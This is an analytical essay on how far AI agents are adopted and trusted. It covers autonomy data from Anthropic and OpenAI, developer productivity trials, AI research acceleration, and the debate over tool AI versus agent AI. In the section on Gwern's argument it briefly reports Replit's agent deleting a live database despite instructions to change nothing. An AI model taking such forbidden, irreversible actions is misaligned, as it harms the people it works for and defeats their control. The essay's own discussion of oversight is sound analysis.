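Figures for generative AI use in China differ widely. The China Internet Network Information Center counted 515 million users in June 2025, or 36.5 per cent of the population. In an online survey for the 2025 white paper of Japan's communications ministry, 81 per cent of Chinese respondents had used generative AI, compared with 69 per cent in the United States, 59 per cent in Germany and 27 per cent in Japan. People who answer online surveys are probably more likely than others to use AI, so the ministry's figures are better for ranking countries than for estimating use in each, and even the ranking assumes that the samples are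 equally skewed.

AI chips are much more geographically concentrated than AI users. Bogaart and colleagues report Epoch AI's estimate that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China, which is roughly 30 times as much per person in the United States as in China. A programmer in Seoul can run an agent on chips in Indiana, so the location of chips doesn't determine who can use AI. Location matters more for a country that wants to run agents within its borders, because long agent runs need so much memory.

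### How much autonomy people grant

Anthropic's February 2026 study of autonomy has the most detailed public data on what users let agents do. It covers 998,481 tool calls by thousands of customers' own agents, along with sessions of Claude Code. Anthropic can follow work in Claude Code from start to finish, but it could only examine the customers' tool calls individually.

Claude Code's longest turns nearly doubled in length over three months, but they make up a very small part of its use. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic found that the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable.

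As users gained experience with the agent, the share of sessions with full automatic approval roughly doubled, but users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for beginners. Users who approve every action seldom need to interrupt, while those who approve automatically may still be supervising the agent and have to step in when the work goes wrong. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction.

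The customers' own agents show a similar pattern. People were involved in 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones, perhaps because approving each of hundreds of steps is impractical. Overall, 73 per cent of calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 80 per cent came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8 per cent of actions appeared to be irreversible, but at that rate an agent that takes thousands of actions could take dozens of irreversible ones.

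Claude made these classifications. Anthropic checked some by hand and found that Claude had sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the 73 per cent is probably too high. But a customer may review an agent's finished work where Anthropic can't see it.

### Could agents handle more autonomy than they get?

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can already handle more autonomy than people give them. It has three main reasons, none of them conclusive.

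The longest turns grew smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, but this is weak evidence that users came to trust the agent more, because a change in who was using the product could also produce a smooth trend. From mid-January the longest turns got somewhat shorter, while the number of users doubled by mid-February. An influx of new users could cause such a fall even if no one changed how they worked. Suppose 0.2 per cent of experienced users' turns last longer than 45 minutes, and none of the newcomers' do. If newcomers account for half of all turns, the 99.9th percentile is 45 minutes. If their share rises to three-quarters, the percentile falls. Anthropic itself suggests this explanation, and also that people went back from hobby projects to narrower work tasks after the holidays. The fall is therefore weak evidence that users trusted the agent less.

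Anthropic's second reason for inferring an overhang comes from its own staff's use of Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Less intervention didn't lead to worse results, but this doesn't show an overhang, because Anthropic released stronger models during those months and staff may have intervened less because the agent needed less help.

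METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks of nearly five hours, though it fails half the time at that length, while the longest turns lasted about 42 minutes. As Anthropic acknowledges, the first figure is human working time and the second is the agent's running time. If the chance of failure were constant throughout a task, the model would succeed 99 per cent of the time only on tasks that take a person about four minutes or less. An agent that works several times faster than a person would finish a four-minute task in about a minute, which is close to the median turn. Users who keep turns short may be choosing sensible task lengths for the reliability they want.

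OpenAI's data on its own researchers are a more direct test. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports how often agents completed research tasks without human help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These people know the tool well and have some of the strongest models available, yet they got an unassisted success on only about a third of the longer tasks. Some of their interventions may have been unnecessary, so the agents' true ability could be higher. But there is little reason to think that users could stop supervising tasks of this length. The rate varied widely by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. An overhang is therefore more plausible for monitoring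 than for writing that code.

### Longer runs and new kinds of users

Data from other firms suggest that the longest runs grew again after February, though not always because agents were doing more work. *AI Agent Autonomy*, by Jellyfish Research, a company that sells software for measuring engineering teams, found that the median Claude Code session lasted one minute and that one in a thousand lasted more than 94 minutes. In this data, a new model did produce a jump. The longest runs on Opus 4.7 rose above 150 minutes soon after its release, then settled near 90 by late April.

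Jellyfish counts idle time as part of a run, so its figures measure time without human input rather than time spent working. One agent in the sample ran for over three hours because it was waiting for automated tests to finish. Another resumed every ten minutes to check something and produced no output. Jellyfish also reports that people were little involved in 83 per cent of the longest turns, but this is partly because human input, by definition, ends a turn.

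Agents have also spread beyond programmers. The Next Web reports that in June 2026 roughly 20 per cent of the five million weekly users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, were not developers. According to OpenAI, the number of non-developers with individual accounts had grown 137-fold since August 2025, from a small base.

The share of individual Codex users who asked at least once for a task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold between January and June 2026. According to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), a model estimated the task lengths, using a 0.1 per cent sample of users who had allowed OpenAI to train on their data. The figures count requests, whether or not Codex completed them successfully.

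Most people who use AI don't use a coding agent, and their use has not moved steadily toward delegation. Anthropic's Economic Index, a recurring analysis of what people do with Claude, distinguishes delegation, in which the user hands over a task, from collaboration, in which the user and the model work on it together. The share of conversations in which users gave an instruction and left the model to carry it out rose from 27 per cent at the start of 2025 to 39 per cent that August, when delegation of all kinds slightly exceeded collaboration. By November 2025, collaboration was ahead again, at 52 per cent of conversations to 45 per cent for delegation. Businesses that built Claude into their own software delegated far more, in 77 per cent of cases in the August data.

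The index also measures use by country. In August 2025, South Korea's use of Claude was 3.7 times what its working-age population would predict, and Singapore's was 4.6 times. Countries with higher use per person tended to delegate less, even after Anthropic adjusted for the kinds of tasks people used it for. This is a reason to treat adoption and autonomy as separate trends, although the data cover only Claude, which Anthropic doesn't offer in China.

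### Whether programmers get faster

AI's effect on programmers' productivity seems to have changed within about a year. In a trial METR ran from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). Many people still cite this result, but the tools tested are now very old.

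METR (2026) reports on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, and 4 per cent less for the 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the results unreliable because the developers' preference for working with AI kept them from taking part as the trial required.

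Some developers refused to join a study that would make them do half their work without AI. Of those who did join, 30 to 50 per cent held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

The tasks developers keep back could hide a large effect. For example, if AI saved 4 per cent of the time on the tasks they submit and 50 per cent on those they keep back, and the latter made up 30 per cent of their work, the true saving would be about 18 per cent. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. The time records also became less reliable once developers started doing other work while they waited for an agent.

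In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) reanalysed the data and found a speed-up of 6 per cent overall and 12 per cent on the tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The difference supports METR's suspicion that the missing tasks would have shown a bigger speed-up.

Developers' own estimates are much larger. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but put the increase in the value of that work at only 1.4 to 2 times, presumably because some of the faster work was not worth much. Even the lower figures may be too high, since the developers in the 2025 trial believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

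### Research speed at Anthropic

Faster programming doesn't necessarily speed up research, so METR has also tried to measure the progress of a whole laboratory. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data.

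The estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before is based on AECI, the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included other developers' models. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

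METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for 80 per cent of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times its previous level. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year.

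Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. The published benchmarks also consist mainly of well-specified tasks, so the finding is stronger for coding and mathematics than for work that needs judgment.

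Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers themselves must be working much more than twice as fast. Capabilities grow through both compute and better methods. If each contributes half of the growth and compute keeps growing at its old rate, progress on methods has to triple for the total to double (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). Progress on methods in turn takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments:

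speed of progress on methods = labour^a × compute^(1 − a)

Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so a is one half. Under that assumption, making progress on methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Because researchers find the easy ideas first, the current multiple might be about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a multiple of about twelve.

The result is sensitive to a. If labour matters more than compute and a is 0.7, tripling the pace takes 4.8 times the labour instead of nine. Kwa (2026) instead starts from the fact that Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that code quality has not fallen, Kwa concludes that coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. Together, the two estimates make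 a substantial speed-up likely, but its size is uncertain.

### Coding-agent spending at OpenAI

OpenAI has published more about how much its researchers use agents than about how much they gain from them. At the start of 2026, the median researcher used agents modestly. By mid-August, the median was more than $600 of inference a day at list prices, and the 90th percentile was more than $7,000. Willison (2026) describes OpenAI's chart as showing a median of about $50 a day in April, $150 in June and $600 in late August. He guesses that the steep rise from late July came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

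Emberson fits a trend to the recent data in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. That pace can't last very long, because six more doublings would take the median researcher's use from $600 to $38,400 a day at list prices. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than what it charges customers.

Spending is an input to research and doesn't measure its results. Researchers also ran a record number of experiments per person in August, but OpenAI notes that they had more compute as well. It expects overall progress to be slower than these figures suggest, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more and more of researchers' time.

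### Profits and national productivity

AI has had small effects in ordinary firms so far. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, nearly nine in ten companies used AI, but 37 per cent reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before. In *Firm Data on AI*, published early in the year, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent in total over the next three. Tabarrok reports that in a Census Bureau survey from the winter of 2025–26, 95.7 per cent of firms saw no change in employment because of AI, and the rest were split about evenly between increases and decreases.

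National statistics don't show a clear effect either. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the past two years.

This is about what one would expect from such light use. Suppose a quarter of the workforce uses AI for 1.5 hours in a 40-hour week and gets three hours' worth of work done in that time. Those workers produce 3.75 per cent more, which raises output per hour across the economy by less than 1 per cent. Spread over two or three years, the gain would be indistinguishable from the ordinary ups and downs of productivity growth. The national figures are therefore consistent with real gains for the people who use AI, but any gains have been too small or too rare to lift the whole economy noticeably.

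### Why the laboratories are ahead

Some of the gap comes from comparing different measures, since an AI company can improve its models twice as fast without increasing its profits. But the laboratories also have an advantage because their staff can use stronger models before anyone else and most of their work is software, which a computer can test. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's study, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Anthropic suggests that trust may grow more slowly in law, medicine and finance, where checking an agent's work can take as much expertise as doing it.

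A laboratory's agents can also access most of the information they need. The code, experiment logs and error messages are already on the company's computers in forms that a model can read. OpenAI's staff say that agents are especially good at fixing problems with internal research systems, and one team stopped holding office hours for researchers who needed such help. In an ordinary firm, the facts behind a decision may be spread across an accounting program, a folder of scanned contracts and a salesperson's memory. In June 2026 OpenAI added connections between Codex and 62 business applications, but a firm still has to decide what an agent may see, and the connections can't provide information that nobody recorded.

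Firms gain more when they reorganise work around agents than when they add AI to existing jobs, partly because a person who alternates steps with an AI has to check each step the AI does. OpenAI's researchers increasingly run four or more agents at once, which changes their job from writing code to assigning and reviewing it. A hospital or a bank would have to change job descriptions, approval rules and perhaps contracts to reorganise work this way, and it has less reason to hurry if it can't tell whether the agents' results are right.

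Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reports that Andrew Hall, a professor at Stanford's business school, asked Claude Code to update a five-year-old paper on voting by mail. With little prompting, the agent gathered new data, ran the analysis and drafted a new paper. Hall then hired a graduate student to audit the work by hand. Much of it was right, but the student found several errors, including a failure to collect some of the data.

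## Whether competition favours AI that acts over AI that advises

If Andrew Hall's agent could only give advice, it would have suggested sources and methods and left the work to Hall. AI safety researchers call such a system a tool AI, and since 2011 they have argued about whether powerful AI could remain one.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed the idea that year, using Google Maps as an example. The program scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would make the same calculation and then drive. Karnofsky thought programmers could usually make a system stop after the calculation, which would keep most of the benefit and avoid much of the danger. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes this proposal and argues that competition would undermine it.

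### Gwern's argument

Gwern, an independent researcher, bases the argument on three premises:

- A person who approves each action adds delay, cost and sometimes errors. As the AI improves, the person accounts for more and more of the total.
- A system that can choose its own data, computation and experiments learns better than one that has to take what it is given.
- Users want results more than advice, so in markets and in war, those who hold back from using agents lose ground to those who don't.

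Gwern concludes that people will prefer agents to tools unless the agents are considerably worse. Regulation, fear of rare disasters or the risk of many systems failing together may slow or stop adoption, but Gwern expects the pressure to adopt agents to remain. Slow adoption therefore doesn't contradict the conclusion, which makes it hard to test. Stronger evidence against it would be firms that tried agents, found them no worse than tools, and went back to tools anyway.

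### What a person in the loop costs

The premise about delay relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a fraction f of a process becomes k times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Gwern applies this to high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a person accounts for half the delay in each decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed.

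The pressure to remove people from decisions grows as AI gets faster. Suppose a decision takes 20 minutes, 10 for the AI and 10 for a person. Removing the person makes the decision twice as fast. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the decision takes 11 minutes with the person and 1 minute without, so removing the person makes it 11 times as fast.

The person's contribution can shrink over time, as it did in "advanced chess", where people played with the help of programs. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose among moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square.

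Driverless taxis also support this premise. Most of the saving comes from removing the driver, and remote workers can introduce mistakes. But it's easy to tell who won a chess game, while Waymo needed years of data to show how safe its cars were. OpenAI's agents still finish only a minority of the longer research tasks without help, so removing the researchers would save their time but leave much of the work unfinished.

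Firms can also require approval for some actions and not others. A trading program, for example, can act without approval within limits on what it buys and how much it can lose. When such limits fail, speed makes the damage worse. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in under an hour. Gwern finds the loss unsurprising, since a firm in that business couldn't stay profitable with many people overseeing its trades.

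### Whether acting helps a system learn

The clearest support for the premise about learning comes from statistics. Suppose a factory wants to find the temperature at which a part fails, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within about one degree. If it tests parts at random temperatures, it needs roughly a thousand tests. If it always tests the middle of the remaining range, it needs ten, because each result halves the range and 2^10 is 1,024. Most real problems offer smaller gains, but an example chosen to settle a doubt is still more informative than another one like those already seen.

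Some skills are almost impossible to learn without acting. Gwern points out that a collection of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a system trained on it would have no successful examples to learn from. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games. It then played against itself, reaching positions that no person had recorded, and went from professional to superhuman strength.

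Much of Gwern's other evidence, however, counts choices inside a computation as actions, such as when a network gives more weight to some parts of its input or spends longer on a hard question. Any modern chatbot does the first, and many do the second, without affecting anything outside the conversation. A developer can also let a model act in a simulated environment during training and then sell a version that only answers questions. The premise therefore supports training models through action much more strongly than it supports letting them act without approval once they are in use.

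Recent agents support that narrower claim. The rapid growth in time horizons coincided with a large expansion of reinforcement learning. Feedback also helps after training. A coding agent that can run the tests finds out whether its repair worked, while an adviser has to wait for the user to report back.

Gwern also gives what the essay calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to do nothing except answer. Gwern acknowledges that this assumes the agent has learned when not to act. Replit's agent, for example, deleted a live database despite instructions to change nothing.

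### Replies to the argument

In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak separates intelligence from agency. A forklift makes its driver stronger without having goals of its own, and Barak thinks a model trained to predict text can do the same for intelligence. He estimated that text prediction took 99.9 per cent of the computing used to build a system like GPT-3.5, leaving very little for whatever turned the model into a chatbot or an agent. A model couldn't take trillions of training steps if it had to act and wait for a reward each time, which fits Ord's later point that a long attempt scored only as a pass or a fail teaches a model very little.

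Barak accepts that agents are useful and doesn't claim that tools alone would bring the same economic benefits. The reply therefore challenges Gwern's account of where intelligence comes from, but not the prediction that agents will win customers. It also suggests that if many agents get most of their ability from the same few models, a world of many agents with competing goals is more likely than one dominated by a single agent.

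Current agents still get their broad knowledge from text prediction, as Barak expected. But the 99.9 per cent figure applies to the models of 2023, and developers have greatly expanded reinforcement learning since then. A training stage's share of the computing is also a poor measure of what it adds. For example, DeepSeek-R1, which its developer trained to reason, could do far more steps in one go than V3, the model it was built on.

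In the 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler expected advanced AI to consist of many services, each with a bounded task, rather than one agent with broad goals of its own. A firm might use one service to design a part, another to test the design and a third to order materials. Gwern describes this as an argument that narrow tools would win economically despite the benefits of agency. Drexler doesn't dismiss worries about agents, and *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as writing that "their importance is assumed, not debated".

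Drexler was partly right. General models have replaced many narrow systems, which counts against his idea of a world of separately built specialists. But firms often give those models bounded jobs, with restricted permissions and a clear endpoint. Anthropic also found that agents cooperate best when they can treat one another as tools, which is close to Drexler's picture even though the same general model may run every service.

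Other proposals would keep the most powerful AI from acting at all. In 2025 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without pursuing goals, and could also judge whether another system's planned action was too dangerous. *LLMs as a planning overhang* argues that restricting agents while promoting language models as tools would probably not work, because researchers would build agents anyway. It also suggests that society might want agents sooner, before very strong planning tools exist for them to use.

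These doubts have held up fairly well. The same Claude models answer questions in a chat window and act in Claude Code, and the main difference is the scaffold, the software around the model. A law that allowed powerful models but banned agents would therefore have to control scaffolds, which are much easier to write than models are to train. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that developers are deliberately making their models more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense.

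*Tools want to become agents* makes an older argument that doesn't depend on competition. If someone asks a very capable AI tool for the best plan to reach a goal, the best plan may be to let the AI pursue the goal itself. One objection in the comments on the post is that nothing would lead a tool to propose this if it was told to do a limited job and then stop. Even if it did, a person would have to accept the plan. But people accept such plans daily when they let an AI agent make a repair instead of following a chatbot's instructions.

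### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025), Tobias Sytsma of the US think tank RAND tried to estimate how much growth an economy would lose by using only AI tools, not agents. He contrasts Gwern's view with that of the physicist Max Tegmark, who argues that controllable tools could transform health care and other fields without the dangers of general agents. He then simulates two extreme cases.

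In both, a country's output is

Y = K^0.35 × [A × (H + ωN)]^0.65

Here K is physical capital, A is the level of technology, H is the number of human workers, N is the number of AI agents and ω is how many people's work each agent does. In Tool World, N is zero, and AI helps only by making human researchers 10 to 90 per cent more productive, which raises A faster. In Agent World, agents work in both production and research. Their number depends on how much computing hardware the country has bought, but from some year between 2026 and 2030 it can grow faster than the hardware as computing gets cheaper.

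Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times, each run covering 2025 to 2045, and drew the uncertain numbers from wide ranges. For example, an agent could do the work of one to ten people, and the country could spend between 0.3 and 10 per cent of its output on computing hardware.

| | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year | Mean output in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
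| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agent World grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World on average, with a median gap of 2.6 points. By 2045 its output was about 3.6 times Tool World's on average. This overstates the typical result, since at the two median growth rates its output would be only about 1.7 times as large after 20 years. The average is higher because growth explodes in some runs, leaving Agent World's output several orders of magnitude larger.

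The size of the gap depended most on how many agents a unit of computing hardware could run, which Sytsma varied by a factor of 1,000. The share of output spent on computing hardware and the agents' productivity in research also mattered a lot. Agents added little to growth in runs where they made up less than a quarter of the research workforce, but eventually added more than 25 percentage points to annual growth where they made up at least 90 per cent.

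Much of the gap follows from how Sytsma defines the two worlds. Human population growth, set at 0.5 to 0.7 per cent a year in the model, limits growth in Tool World, while Agent World can manufacture workers. Agent World also assumes that developers have solved the safety problems, that an agent can replace a person in any task, and that the change causes no unemployment or unrest. Sytsma states these assumptions openly and calls the faster growth unsurprising. The simulations are useful for estimating how much agents could be worth if they worked as hoped, but they provide no evidence that agents will work that way.

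In about 2 per cent of runs, Tool World grew faster, by around 0.1 points a year. This happened when computing was scarce and agents were inefficient. The model may exaggerate even this small advantage, because its equation for research in Agent World leaves out the boost that tools give human researchers in Tool World, although a real economy with weak agents could keep using its tools.

Sytsma also calculates that Tool World's safety would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's output to make up for its slower growth through 2045, depending on how much society dislikes risk. Sytsma notes that this is a low bar if the alternative carries a real chance of human extinction.

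### Economists who expect bottlenecks

Daron Acemoglu, who won the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, expects far smaller effects. He estimates the productivity gain by multiplying the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. In Fortune (2024), he estimated that AI would meaningfully affect only about 4.6 per cent of US tasks within a decade, partly because so many jobs involve physical work or dealing with people. Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) puts the gain in total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour and capital, at no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. The two figures imply an average cost saving of about 14 per cent per affected task. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives his estimate of the total GDP increase as 1.1 to 1.6 per cent over the decade.

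The multiplication is sound, but its inputs were estimated before useful agents existed. If AI affected 20 per cent of tasks and saved 30 per cent on each, the same method would give a 6 per cent gain. Acemoglu hasn't changed his view much. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reports an estimate of about 0.55 per cent over the next decade. By contrast, Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, saw signs of gains from AI in revised national data by March 2026.

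Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, expects AI to be transformative but slow, because the slowest essential tasks limit the whole economy. Suppose a process takes 100 hours and AI can speed up 90 of them. Making that part ten times faster cuts the total to 19 hours, and making it instant cuts the total only to 10. Better AI for those steps then saves no more time, but halving the remaining 10 hours would double the speed of the process again.

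Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, extend this idea to a whole economy. If tasks that account for a share s of GDP become infinitely productive, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The elasticity σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At zero, tasks can't replace each other. Software is about 2 per cent of GDP, so if σ is 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2 per cent. Automating all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of GDP, would raise output by just under a fifth if σ is 0.3, and would more than triple it if σ is 0.75. The result therefore depends heavily on σ, and nobody knows its exact value.

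Jones and Tonetti also simulate gradual automation. If automation continues at the pace of the US private sector since 1950, economic growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040 and then explodes before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth can't speed up much until AI has automated the vast majority of the bottlenecks.

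The history of computing gives this view some support. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) repeats Jones's observation that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet growth in US income per person has stayed at about 2 per cent a year. But earlier computers automated a limited set of tasks, and general agents might remove bottlenecks much faster. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, arguing that automation will come sooner than Jones assumes. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

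Jones and Gwern both reason from Amdahl's law. Jones infers that the remaining human tasks will hold back growth, while Gwern infers that firms will try hard to automate those tasks. Slow national growth wouldn't refute Gwern's argument, because a firm that cuts its costs by 5 per cent can take customers from its rivals even if the economy hardly grows.

Competition can also spread agents that bring little or no overall benefit. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applications, which have become so easy to send that many employers now receive several times as many. Suppose 100 people each apply for 10 jobs, then all use agents to apply for 100. Their average chance of finding work stays the same and employers have ten times as many applications to read, but anyone who stops using an agent falls behind the rest.

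### What could weaken the pressure

A rule that applies to every competitor can remove the competitive disadvantage of keeping people involved. If all trading firms had to get human approval for large orders, none would lose business to a faster rival by waiting for it. China's staffing rule for driverless cars worked this way, but regulators have since loosened it, which shows that they may relax such rules as the technology improves. A national rule also can't bind firms abroad. Sytsma's model leaves out rivalry between countries, but it implies that a country that adopted agents could grow far faster than a country that refused them.

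In slides for a talk on the same subject, Jones (2026) notes that AI developers don't bear all the risks they create, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the money on safety. Such a tax might fund useful research, but it would do little to make firms choose people over agents. If an agent costs 3 per cent as much as a person, as in METR's data, then even after a tax that doubled its cost, it would cost only 6 per cent as much.

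Liability could have a more direct effect. Suppose an agent saves a firm $900 on a task but has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $200,000 loss. A human review costs $600 and catches nine in ten of these errors. The table shows the firm's average result per task.

| | Firm pays a quarter of the loss | Firm pays the whole loss |
|---|---|---|
| No review | Gain of $400 | Loss of $1,100 |
| Human review | Gain of $250 | Gain of $100 |

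When customers or bystanders bear most of the loss, a firm that reviews the work earns $150 less per task than one that doesn't, so competition rewards the careless firm. When the firm bears the whole loss, only reviewed work is profitable. Firms can be made to bear the loss only if the injured party can show who was responsible and the firm has enough money to pay. Shahidi and colleagues expect that blame will be hard to assign when agents fail, and the EU's new product liability rules don't cover ordinary business losses.

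Customers can create a similar incentive by paying for oversight. In the left-hand column, reviewing the work becomes the better choice once customers will pay more than $150 extra for it. Patients and people buying legal advice might do so, and in some jobs, such as running a kindergarten class, the person is much of what the customer is paying for. In other markets, customers can't easily tell a careful review from an employee approving work without checking it, so they would need audits or published error rates before they could reward firms that review carefully.
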